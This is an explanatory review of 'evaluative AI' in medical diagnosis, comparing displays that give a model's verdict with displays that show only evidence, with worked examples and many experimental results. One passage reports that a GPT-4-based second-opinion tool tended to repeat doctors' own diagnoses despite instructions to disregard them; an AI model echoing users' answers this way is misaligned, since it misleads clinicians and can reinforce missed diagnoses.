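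Good's remedy is to calculate each weight given all the evidence already used, so that a repeated finding gets a weight of zero. The total is then right, but the separate bars depend on the order in which the system counts the findings. Whichever it counts second, the irregular border or the jagged outline, looks irrelevant. The system also needs enough data to know how often findings occur together in each disease.

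### Evidence about the lesion and evidence about the model

The calculation requires an estimate of how often melanomas bleed. If that figure comes from patients with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, the weight is evidence about the lesion. For the many models that cannot supply such probabilities, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them from the model's own predictions instead of the true answers. The weight then depends on how often bleeding occurs in lesions that the model classifies as melanoma.

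The difference matters most when the model is wrong. Take 100 melanomas, of which 20 bleed, and 100 carcinomas, of which 60 bleed. Suppose the model gets them all right except 15 bleeding melanomas, which it calls carcinoma. Of the 85 lesions it calls melanoma, 5 bleed, and of the 115 it calls carcinoma, 75 bleed. Bleeding should be worth 1.10 in favour of carcinoma over melanoma, but it is worth 2.41 when calculated from the model's predictions. A doctor with one of the misdiagnosed patients would see unusually strong evidence for carcinoma because the model makes that mistake.

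Evidence about the model can still help people catch errors, such as when the model reacted to a pen mark. But it misleads anyone who reads "bleeding counts strongly for carcinoma" as a fact about carcinoma rather than about the model. Evidence about the lesion can mislead too, sometimes purely by chance. According to a formula of Turing's that Good reports, evidence that favours the truth by 9 decibans on average will point against it about one time in six.

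### SHAP contributions as pros and cons

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used ways of explaining a model. It divides the model's output for a case among the features of that case. It starts from the average output, adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order of adding the features.

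Suppose a model gives the correct probabilities for our lesion. Its probability of melanoma starts at 33%. Adding the irregular border first raises it to 62%, and the bleeding then lowers it to 44%. In the other order, the bleeding lowers it to 22% and the border raises it to 44%. Averaged over the two orders, the border adds 25 percentage points and the bleeding subtracts 14. A designer can calculate these contributions for each diagnosis and list the positive ones as pros and the negative ones as cons. Unlike weights of evidence, these numbers add up exactly, which makes the verdict even easier to recover.

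*An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, describes EADS, a system that builds a display from scores like these. EADS runs several explanation methods on one model. A feature is a pro if its score is above a threshold $k$, a con if it is below $-k$, and neutral in between. A language model then presents the results in conversation. In the paper's made-up example, a user asks why a job advertisement could be for a data scientist, and the system replies that the title contains "Data" but not words like "Python" or "R."

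EADS also reports how much the explanation methods agree, from 0 for an even split between pro and con to 1 for unanimity. High agreement is a reason to believe that the feature affected the model, but not that the model is right, because all the methods are explaining the same model.

The threshold can exclude evidence for rare diseases. SHAP contributions usually measure changes in probability, and a finding that triples the odds of a disease raises a probability of 33% to 60%, but a probability of 1% to only 3%. With a threshold of 0.05, the finding would be a pro for the common disease and neutral for the rare one. In a screening clinic where few patients have melanoma, a doctor who asked for the evidence for melanoma could get an empty list. The weight of evidence would be ln 3 for both diseases.

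Overlapping features cause a different problem. If the model treats "irregular border" and "jagged outline" as the same thing, SHAP splits the credit between them, and each contributes about 13 points instead of 25. With a threshold of 0.14 (14 points), both become neutral while bleeding, at −15, remains a con, so the doctor would see only evidence against melanoma.

### Visual concepts in images

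The skin tool EvaSKan works with concepts, which are visual features larger than a single pixel. Each concept's score is its weight of evidence. The tool uses concepts because a photograph doesn't come with a list of findings, and telling a doctor that one pixel favours melanoma would be useless.

The system finds features in an image in two ways. The first uses 12 concepts with medical names, such as "blue whitish veil" and "irregular streaks." For each concept, Le and colleagues trained the system on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. In the second, the software finds recurring patterns without named concepts and labels them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8." This can pick up something that nobody thought to name, but the doctor has to work out from the highlighted patches what Feature 3 is, and it might be hair. Le and colleagues suggest that doctors should ignore dense hair even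 if its weight is high, and their house-price paper adds a multiplier to the formula that a person can set to zero for an irrelevant feature. A doctor can only discount a feature in this way after recognising it.

The researchers tested the diagnoses on 140 images, 20 for each condition. With the best of three underlying networks, the original model had an F1 score of 80.3, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The version with eight unnamed concepts scored 80.6, and the version with named concepts scored 79.5. So the tool can reduce an image to a handful of concepts with little or no loss of accuracy.

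Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but it is only indirect support, because a system can reach the right diagnosis after highlighting normal skin and calling it "irregular streaks." The skin images had no concept labels to check against, so the researchers trained the named concepts on a different collection. They left evaluation by medical experts to future work.

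The weights in EvaSKan therefore mix the two kinds of evidence. A dermatologist can judge from training whether irregular streaks favour melanoma, which is a claim about skin disease, and can look at the patch to check the network's reading that it contains irregular streaks. Named concepts make both checks possible, which is a good reason to prefer them even if they make the system slightly less accurate.

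### Passages from a language model

A language model connected to a search tool can take a question and a possible answer, search a set of documents, and return passages as evidence for and against that answer. A doctor considering a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma might get a textbook paragraph on how often these tumors bleed and a case report of a melanoma that looked like one.

These passages are evidence about the world, because people wrote them without knowing the model's verdict. The model still affects what the doctor reads, since it writes the search terms, picks the passages and often summarises them. It may miss an important article, or describe a neutral passage as support. The passages also have no weights. To weight the case report, somebody would have to estimate how likely such a report would be to turn up if the patient did not have melanoma. Counting passages is a poor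 substitute, because five articles that repeat one study would count that study five times.

### Argument graphs

All these methods connect findings directly to answers. Medical reasoning often has steps in between. For example, a cough suggests pneumonia, and pneumonia calls for antibiotics. Yin and colleagues propose representing such chains as a graph. Each piece of evidence and each hypothesis is a node with an initial weight between 0 and 1. Weighted links between nodes mark support or attack. A formula then calculates each node's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of the nodes that support or attack it.

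The illustration from Yin and colleagues has symptoms at the bottom, diagnoses in the middle and treatments at the top. When every initial weight is 0.5 and every link is set to 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics each get a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. These strengths are not probabilities, and they add up to 1.11. They are useful for ranking the options, though Yin and colleagues say the ranking is not a final decision. Even so, a person who sees one option ranked first has seen a verdict. Miller's shortlist avoids this by leaving the options unranked.

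Yin and colleagues also set out principles that a good ranking should follow. One is that new evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank. This does not prevent double counting, because a second node for the jagged outline can only raise melanoma's rank or leave it unchanged. Another principle is that small changes in the evidence should not overturn the ranking, but Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing formulas satisfy it.

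The main advantage of a graph is that people can change it. A doctor who notices that two nodes describe the same finding can set one to zero and see how the ranking changes. The doctor can also attack a piece of evidence, for example by adding that the lesion bled because the patient scratched it. With a SHAP chart, the doctor could only ignore the bar for that evidence.

The source of the nodes and links determines whether the strengths are informative about the patient. Yin and colleagues assume that the graph is correct, and they call building one from real sources a core bottleneck. If a language model writes the arguments, some of them may be false, and the formula will process them the same way as true ones. Users can also add misleading evidence, by mistake or on purpose. Yin and colleagues suggest restricting who may contribute and giving less weight to less trustworthy sources.

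## The case for giving the verdict

A doctor who is given weights of evidence, SHAP contributions or retrieved passages still has to combine them into a diagnosis. A recommendation design does this step for the doctor, and the oldest argument for it is that people combine evidence badly.

### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using the same information. Suppose a parole board knows a prisoner's age, criminal record and conduct in prison, and wants to predict whether he will reoffend. Its members can talk the case over or put the facts into an equation. Grove and Meehl call the discussion a clinical method and the equation a mechanical one in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). For his 1954 book,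 Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the experts clearly beat the formula in at most one.

By the 1990s there were 136 such comparisons, covering many kinds of prediction. Grove and Meehl report that the formula almost always did as well as the experts or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%.

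One advantage of a formula is that it gives bleeding the same weight in every patient, whereas a doctor who missed a bleeding melanoma on Friday may give it too much weight on Monday. A formula also adds correctly. In the near tie between melanoma and carcinoma, the totals were 0.60 and 0.88, and a doctor judging the bars by eye could easily put them in the wrong order. On this view, an evidence-only display divides the work badly, because the model calculates how much each finding counts but the person has to add them up.

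But a formula's average advantage is little help in predicting who will notice its errors. Suppose the formula is right on 80 lesions out of 100, and a doctor working alone is right on 70. The doctor might be right on all 20 lesions the formula gets wrong and on 50 of the others, or on none of those 20 and on 70 of the others. The formula is right on 10 more lesions than the doctor in either case, but the doctor could catch all of its errors in the first case and none in the second.

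Meehl himself gave a famous example of an error that a person would catch. A formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always does. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. A doctor who learns that the patient has been scratching the lesion is in a similar position. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that when experts are free to overrule a formula, they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

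### Intelligence analysts and the grid

Intelligence agencies have tried to improve how people combine evidence by having them set it out on paper. Their best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. It closely resembles evaluative AI, except that the analyst does the work without an AI. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, for example from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. They add up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. American and British government handbooks recommend the technique, which Dhami et al. (2019) find surprising given how little research has tested it.

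In a randomised trial of 50 British intelligence analysts, half learned ACH and had to use it, and the others worked however they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes in a fictional region. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%, and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, were in each tribe. They also knew which of the 12 the man had.

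The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. The ACH group's probabilities were also further from the ones that Bayes' rule gives, differing by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the analysts who had not used the technique did better on both measures.

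ACH did make analysts much better at judging which pieces of evidence were useful. The correlation between their ratings and the true usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 in the control group. But this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

Simple arithmetic helped far more. For example, if an analyst's probabilities were 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers could subtract 5 points from each so that they added up to 100%. Corrections like this cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it by 61%. The analysts had every number they needed but combined them badly, much as Meehl would have predicted.

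Real intelligence varies in quality. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of ACH used numerical evidence that people could assume was perfectly accurate. They tested the technique on evidence that varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content, and again found no advantage.

These trials count more against ACH than against the general idea of showing people evidence. Users of ACH are supposed to ignore support for a hypothesis. If four findings fitted melanoma very well and one fitted it very badly, melanoma would rank below a keratosis that hardly any finding supported but that only one finding counted mildly against. Dhami et al. add that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as was the case with the four tribes. Also, 80%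 of the control group drew a similar grid unprompted, so most of them had a display of evidence too.

The layout of the grid also matters. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university judged a made-up case with two hypotheses. One had more evidence in its favour, but the other was stronger once the evidence against each was also counted. Most people who saw ACH's standard layout, or plain text, picked the hypothesis with more support. Most of those who saw the same grid turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, picked the other one. Designers of evaluative AI could take this as a reason to show each diagnosis and its evidence in a single row.

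The experiments can't show whether a grid helps people catch a machine's wrong answer, because no machine had given the participants one. Evaluative AI also spares its users from rating the evidence, but they must still combine it themselves, which is the step where the analysts failed.

### When the hidden answer is right

A system that hides its verdicts hides the right ones along with the wrong ones. If the system's accuracy is $a$, withholding the verdict changes the share of correct decisions by

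$$\text{change} = (1-a)\,G - a\,L$$

where $G$ is the rise in the catch rate, and $L$ is the rise in the share of the system's correct cases that the person gets wrong. Suppose the system is right on 95 lesions out of 100, and withholding its verdict raises the catch rate from 30% to 80%. The doctors gain 2.5 correct diagnoses per 100 lesions. They lose all of that gain if they also go wrong on another 2.6% of the 95 lesions that the system got right, and the margin shrinks further as systems improve. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so a hospital that fears a missed melanoma much more than a needless biopsy would have to weight them.

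In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) measured how much people can gain from a bare verdict. Thirteen doctors classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing chronic otitis media (here, a hole in the eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they classified the photographs again, in a different order, with the AI's answer but no confidence figure, heatmap or reasons. The AI alone was right on 95 of the 100.

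| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Otology professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Over the 1,300 readings, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the doctor's original, correct answer, so it is very unlikely to have caused the change. Yi and colleagues think these doctors read the same image differently after three months.

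The doctors did worse with the AI on the five images it got wrong, which account for 65 of the readings. The published counts imply that they got between 41 and 46 of these readings right without the AI and exactly eight fewer with it, so the share they got right fell from about two-thirds to a little over half. On the images that the AI got right, the doctors gained 346 correct readings. Someone who defends recommendations can base much of their case on comparing that gain with the loss of eight.

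The study may overstate the gain. Every doctor worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from remembering the images. If doctors changed 33 correct answers for no reason connected with the AI, they probably changed some wrong ones without its influence too. The photographs were also easier than average, because the researchers kept only those on which two specialists had independently agreed. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 54% to 87%.

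A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared the verdict with no help at all. A screen that only highlighted a line of fluid or the edge of a hole might have helped the residents almost as much. The experiment also gives a reason to worry about the junior residents, who gained the most. When they started with a different answer from the AI and did not adopt its answer, they were right only 8 times out of 48. Senior residents and professors in the same situation were right 25 times out of 56.

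### Why the pair can do worse than its better half

A defender of recommendations can also point out that people often lose accuracy by departing from a better system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but they scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the people alone and the AI alone. The losses came in decision tasks rather than creative ones. Adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was the better of the two, though the pair tended to beat both when the people were better.

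Recent medical research fits this pattern. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe three randomised trials in which doctors using a language model showed no clear advantage over the model alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

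These findings are also a problem for recommendation designs. If a system is better than its users and their involvement only makes the results worse, the natural conclusion is to let the system decide, not to have it make suggestions. In nearly all of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Most of the losses therefore happened under the kind of design the argument is meant to support, and Miller could reasonably blame the design for some of them. An average over all decisions also doesn't show whether the people who lowered the overall score were catching the mistakes that mattered most.

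### Thinking before seeing the answer

There are several compromises between printing the verdict at the top of the screen and never showing it. The best known is cognitive forcing, which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to swap so that the meal would have fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was sometimes wrong.

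Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing versions, people had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice and then decide whether to change it, or wait while the AI appeared to be working. Over-reliance was lower with cognitive forcing than with immediate suggestions, but it did not disappear. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, though the second group probably needed more help.

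Cognitive forcing keeps most of the benefit of a correct verdict, because everyone can still see the verdict in the end. Miller's objection, that the system still picks the answer to discuss, applies to all three versions. But a doctor who settled on melanoma before seeing the system's verdict of carcinoma has at least two hypotheses to compare, one of which the doctor reached unaided.

A year later, Gajos and Mamykina's *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) gave defenders of evidence-only displays some support. In three experiments, participants again made choices about nutrition. Seeing an AI's recommendation with an explanation improved their decisions but taught them nothing about nutrition that they could use later without help. The result was the same when they chose before seeing the recommendation. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion,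 their decisions improved and they also learned. Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people have to think harder about an explanation when it doesn't come with an answer.

This is a good argument for withholding the verdict from trainees, who will one day have to work without the system or check it. It is less relevant to the catch rate, because the experiments measured how well people decided and how much they learned, not how often they noticed bad advice. Both papers are also several years old, and their participants were members of the public making choices with nothing at stake, using an AI scripted by the researchers.

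### The AI as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the order in which 70 American doctors and an AI gave their diagnoses. The AI was a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group first answered with the help of ordinary medical references, then gave their answers to the AI and received its second opinion. The system could also produce a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses and commenting on the evidence for and against each.

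Two physicians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary references, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI as a first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it.

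The doctors who saw the AI's verdict first scored three points higher overall than those who thought for themselves first. If an early verdict does harm by anchoring people, they should have scored lower. The difference was small enough to be chance, since the researchers had planned for enough cases to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the verdict first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The groups were almost equal at listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. So thinking for themselves first gave doctors no measurable benefit, at least with a system that was usually better than they were.

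The second opinion also had a flaw. The doctors had to paste their own answers into the chat, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases, but in only 3% of the cases where it answered first. A doctor who had missed a melanoma could therefore see the AI repeat the mistake and give reasons for it. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI answer before the doctor types anything and then hiding its answer until the doctor has finished.

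The scores don't separate the cases that the AI got wrong, so they don't show how often doctors caught its errors. The closest figures come from the second-opinion group, where scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. One doctor in the other group caught a factual error. The AI had described a patient as having a fever, the doctor objected that the case notes didn't mention one, and the AI conceded that 99.6°F was not technically a fever. The doctor could catch this because the AI gave its reasons along with its diagnoses, and the doctor could check those reasons against the notes.

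### Showing only some of the verdicts

Another compromise is selective prediction, in which the system withholds its verdict on some cases, usually the ones where it is unsure. If the system could withhold exactly its wrong verdicts, people would still benefit from every correct one. Researchers have mostly tested this in simulations, which assume that a person who gets no verdict will decide as they would without the AI.

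Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions about every patient. They handled three cases without AI, then six with it. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's scores. For the others, the system hid its wrong scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you." To make this more realistic, the researchers also hid some correct scores, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

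The results below are for the decisions on which the system would withhold its score. The AI got nearly all of these decisions wrong.

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI's score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores clearly lowered clinicians' accuracy, by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered 5 points, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Overtreatment returned to normal, but clinicians left more illness untreated than they did without AI, about as much as when they saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients. The clinicians' diagnoses followed the same general pattern as their treatments.

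The formulas for sensitivity and threshold help to separate two changes here, if the signal is a condition that the patient really has. The averages in the table give a sensitivity of about 0.75 without AI, 0.10 when the screen shows the wrong scores, which is close to guessing, and 0.43 when the system withholds them. The threshold rises from −0.12 without AI to about zero with withheld scores. So clinicians who knew that the AI was withholding something were worse at telling who was ill than clinicians without AI, and they also wanted a little more evidence before treating.

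Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Both explanations depend on one score being missing while others are shown. A display with neither verdicts nor a shortlist like Miller's avoids the first problem, because it leaves out the same information for every patient.

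Experience may reduce the effect. Among clinicians who had used a decision aid before, the rate of untreated illness was only 2 percentage points higher when scores were withheld than when there was no AI, compared with 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, and the study was not designed to compare subgroups. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later results.

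Even this partial recovery depended on the researchers using the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. No working system has those diagnoses. A hospital's system would have to rely on its own confidence, like the schemes that send a model's low-confidence cases to human raters, so it would still show its most confident mistakes.

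## Does hiding the verdict help people catch more errors?

Four experiments have directly compared a recommendation with a display that hides the verdict and shows evidence instead. Miller is an author of three of them. In one of those three, people who saw only evidence accepted far fewer of the model's mistakes than people who saw a recommendation. In the fourth experiment, people who could call up evidence made worse estimates on average than people who had no AI. These two experiments compared different displays and measured different things, so their results may not conflict.

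### Twelve houses, six wrong verdicts

Le and colleagues recruited 302 members of the public online and asked them to price 12 houses by dividing 100 points between a low, a medium and a high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right on six and wrong on six. Its predictions were nearly certain for three of the houses it got right and three it got wrong, and uncertain for the rest.

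Participants didn't know how often the model was wrong. One group saw its verdict along with the evidence for and against that verdict. Another group saw the same evidence without the verdict or a label identifying which price the evidence was about. The last group could see the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the verdict.

| | Verdict with its evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for every price |
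|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The average person who saw the verdict agreed with the model on about 4.4 of its six mistakes. With evidence for every price, that fell to 3.2, but people also disagreed with the model on more of its six right answers (1.5 instead of 1.1). The catch rate rose from 26% to 47% if the percentages follow the printed formula, but those two figures are upper limits if the percentages follow the written definition.

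In this experiment, the unlabelled evidence reduced over-reliance as much as the full display did, although people could hardly use it. In a second study by Le and colleagues, 95 other people did the same task and explained each choice in writing. Those with unlabelled evidence often ignored it and judged the house by its features. The most likely explanation is that removing the verdict reduced over-reliance, whatever replaced it.

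Labelling the evidence helped on the houses the model got right. Without a verdict or labels, people rejected 41% of the model's right answers, and labels reduced that to 24%. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, an explanation without a recommendation improved people's decisions. Le and colleagues think the results may differ because participants in the nutrition experiments could more easily see what the explanation implied.

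The combined effect can be seen by comparing how often people agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong. If over-reliance means what the written definition says, people who saw the verdict agreed with 82% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. The figures were 59% and 54% with unlabelled evidence, and 76% and 53% with evidence for every price. If agreement is treated as a yes-or-no choice, these averages give a sensitivity of about 0.28 with the verdict, 0.12 with unlabelled evidence and 0.61 with evidence for every price. Showing evidence for every price therefore made people both harder to convince and better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, though 0.61 is still poor. This is the best experimental result so far for Miller's proposal.

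The choice of houses made the test easier in one way, because the model was wrong on half of them, which favors any display that makes people agree with it less. It also made the test harder, because near ties were as common among the right verdicts as among the wrong ones. Models are usually wrong more often when two answers are nearly tied, so people can normally treat a near tie as a clue to a mistake. Here, a participant who noticed that low and medium were almost level learned nothing about whether the model had picked correctly.

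The Brier scores are less impressive than the reliance figures. The improvement from 0.29 to 0.27 was statistically significant, but it was only about a third of the standard deviation between participants. People were overconfident with all three displays, and the average score in every group was worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on every answer.

The written explanations also show that people can still catch an error when they see the verdict. One participant overruled a recommendation because the house was very old and the recommendation didn't seem to account for that. People who had evidence for every price referred to it more than the other groups did on 10 of the 12 houses. This helped them less on the one house where the evidence was misleading and everyone followed it.

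### Four incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the same idea on 375 people in Germany. For each of four people, participants read 20 facts, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Miller recommends his design for rare decisions with something at stake, so Kornowicz used few cases and paid well for each. Participants earned up to £6 for accuracy on top of a fixed £3, whereas Le and colleagues offered £2 to anyone who got at least nine houses right.

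The AI was a simple statistical model that would have been right on 15 of the 20 people in the pool. Its verdict was a suggested probability. Its evidence came from SHAP contributions, sorted into pros and cons and shown as both bars and sentences. In the version closest to Miller's design, participants had to press one button to see the pros and another to see the cons.

| | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
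|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Verdict and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The model alone scored 0.178, and leaving the slider at 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Evidence on request produced the worst average, although Kornowicz had predicted it would produce the best estimates. However, the test for any difference among the five groups gave a p-value of 0.154 after correction for testing several hypotheses.

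Evidence on request did no measurable good and may have done some harm, although Kornowicz's test found no significant difference. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the gap between the best and worst groups is about three times its standard error, which would ordinarily count as a real difference. But it is the widest of ten possible gaps, and picking out the widest gap afterwards tends to exaggerate it. The test also compares people's ranks rather than their scores, so a few participants who were very confident and very wrong count for less. The evidence-on-request group probably contained several such people, since its scores varied most.

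One possible reason is that people didn't use the evidence much. Only 57 of the 91 participants (63%) opened it in every round. Those who did usually pressed both buttons within a few seconds of each other, so they were opening everything available rather than forming a hunch, asking for the evidence against it and then reconsidering, as Miller pictured. But low use can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the same evidence without having to press anything did only slightly better than people with no AI, and that difference was well within chance.

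Afterwards, participants described how they had made their estimates. Among those without AI, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the people they had judged, and the average was 3.1 facts. Among those who could request evidence from the AI, the figures were 55% and 1.6 facts. Kornowicz suggests that people relied on the AI for some of their thinking. But participants with an AI could also write about the AI itself, and about half of them did, which could explain the drop. Among the groups with AI, people who saw only the verdict mentioned the most facts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if evidence made people think about the case and verdicts stopped them.

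Kornowicz reports the quality of the estimates but not the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. The experiment would have been a weak test of the catch rate anyway. The model was wrong about 5 of the 20 people and each participant saw four people, so participants saw one mistake on average, and about 28% would have seen none.

### The same displays, side by side

Kornowicz lists several ways the income experiment differed from the house-price experiment. Judging whether an income is above the median is more objective than sorting a house into a price band, and the rewards were higher. Kornowicz also added text, because people in a pretest had trouble understanding bar charts like Le and colleagues'. The evidence-on-request screen started empty in the income experiment, but in the house-price experiment it opened with evidence for the low price already showing, which could have served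 as an anchor.

All of these might matter, but a more basic difference is that Le and colleagues' recommendation came with evidence. The fair comparison in Kornowicz's table is therefore between "verdict and evidence" and "evidence only, always visible," where the second group did better, at 0.185 against 0.201. This gap is similar in direction and size to the one in the house-price experiment, but it is smaller than its standard error, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Le and colleagues' result. The results appear to conflict because Kornowicz's participants did well with the bare verdict and badly with evidence on request, two displays that Le and colleagues didn't test.

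The success of the bare verdict may not be a fluke. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 also did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Explanations from a language model made people more confident even when the model was wrong. If showing evidence beside a verdict mainly makes the verdict more persuasive, then Le and colleagues compared evaluative AI with a weak version of the approach of giving a verdict.

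The number of possible answers also affects what an evidence-only display can do. An income is either above the median or below it, so evidence for one answer is evidence against the other, and the display can't remind people of a third option they had neglected. People can also work out the hidden verdict more easily from two sets of bars than from three.

Model quality also affects how much people lose when the AI's advice is withheld. Kornowicz's model was only a little better than the participants, as 44% of the people without AI beat it, so people had little to lose by not seeing its advice.

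### A lower bar for saying yes

Benk and Miller also included a group without AI, and they measured people's evidence thresholds as well as their accuracy. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The researchers generated the AI's answers in advance with GPT-4 and arranged for 70% of them to be right.

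One group had no AI. Others saw the AI's verdict alone, the verdict with an explanation and some indication of uncertainty, or the verdict with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without seeing any verdict. These are the estimated differences in threshold from the group without AI, each with a standard error of 0.06:

| | Change in evidence threshold |
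|---|---|
| Verdict alone | −0.19 |
| Verdict with explanation | −0.34 |
| Verdict with exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a verdict | −0.09 |

Compared with people working alone, all three groups with a verdict needed significantly less evidence to say that a theme was present, while the group without one did not differ significantly. The groups did not differ significantly in Brier scores or sensitivity.

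Benk and Miller estimate that people without AI have a threshold of 1.16, which is very strict. Someone with that threshold and a sensitivity of 1 would spot about 25% of the real themes and wrongly accept 5% of the false ones. If their threshold fell by 0.34, as it did with a verdict and explanation, they would spot 37% and wrongly accept 9%. Benk and Miller give the example of forensic analysts who match suspects to digital files. An analyst whose threshold fell this much would identify about 50% more culprits and accuse almost twice as many innocent people.

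The paper calls this a "hidden bias" because accuracy doesn't reveal it. The name is slightly unfair, because a threshold of zero favours neither kind of error and people without AI were well above zero, so the verdicts moved participants towards neutrality. That shift could be terrible in a criminal investigation, but it might be exactly what a hospital wants when screening for melanoma. The experiment shows that a recommendation can change how much evidence people require, but somebody still has to decide how much is appropriate.

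The contrast with evidence alone is also less firm than it first appears. Exploring the evidence without a verdict lowered the threshold by 0.09, and a verdict alone lowered it by 0.19. If the groups were of similar size, the difference of 0.10 is less than twice its standard error. The difference from evidence alone is clear only when the verdict comes with an explanation, where it is 0.25. This fits Miller's complaint that ordinary explanations persuade people, but it makes a weaker case against showing a verdict without an explanation.

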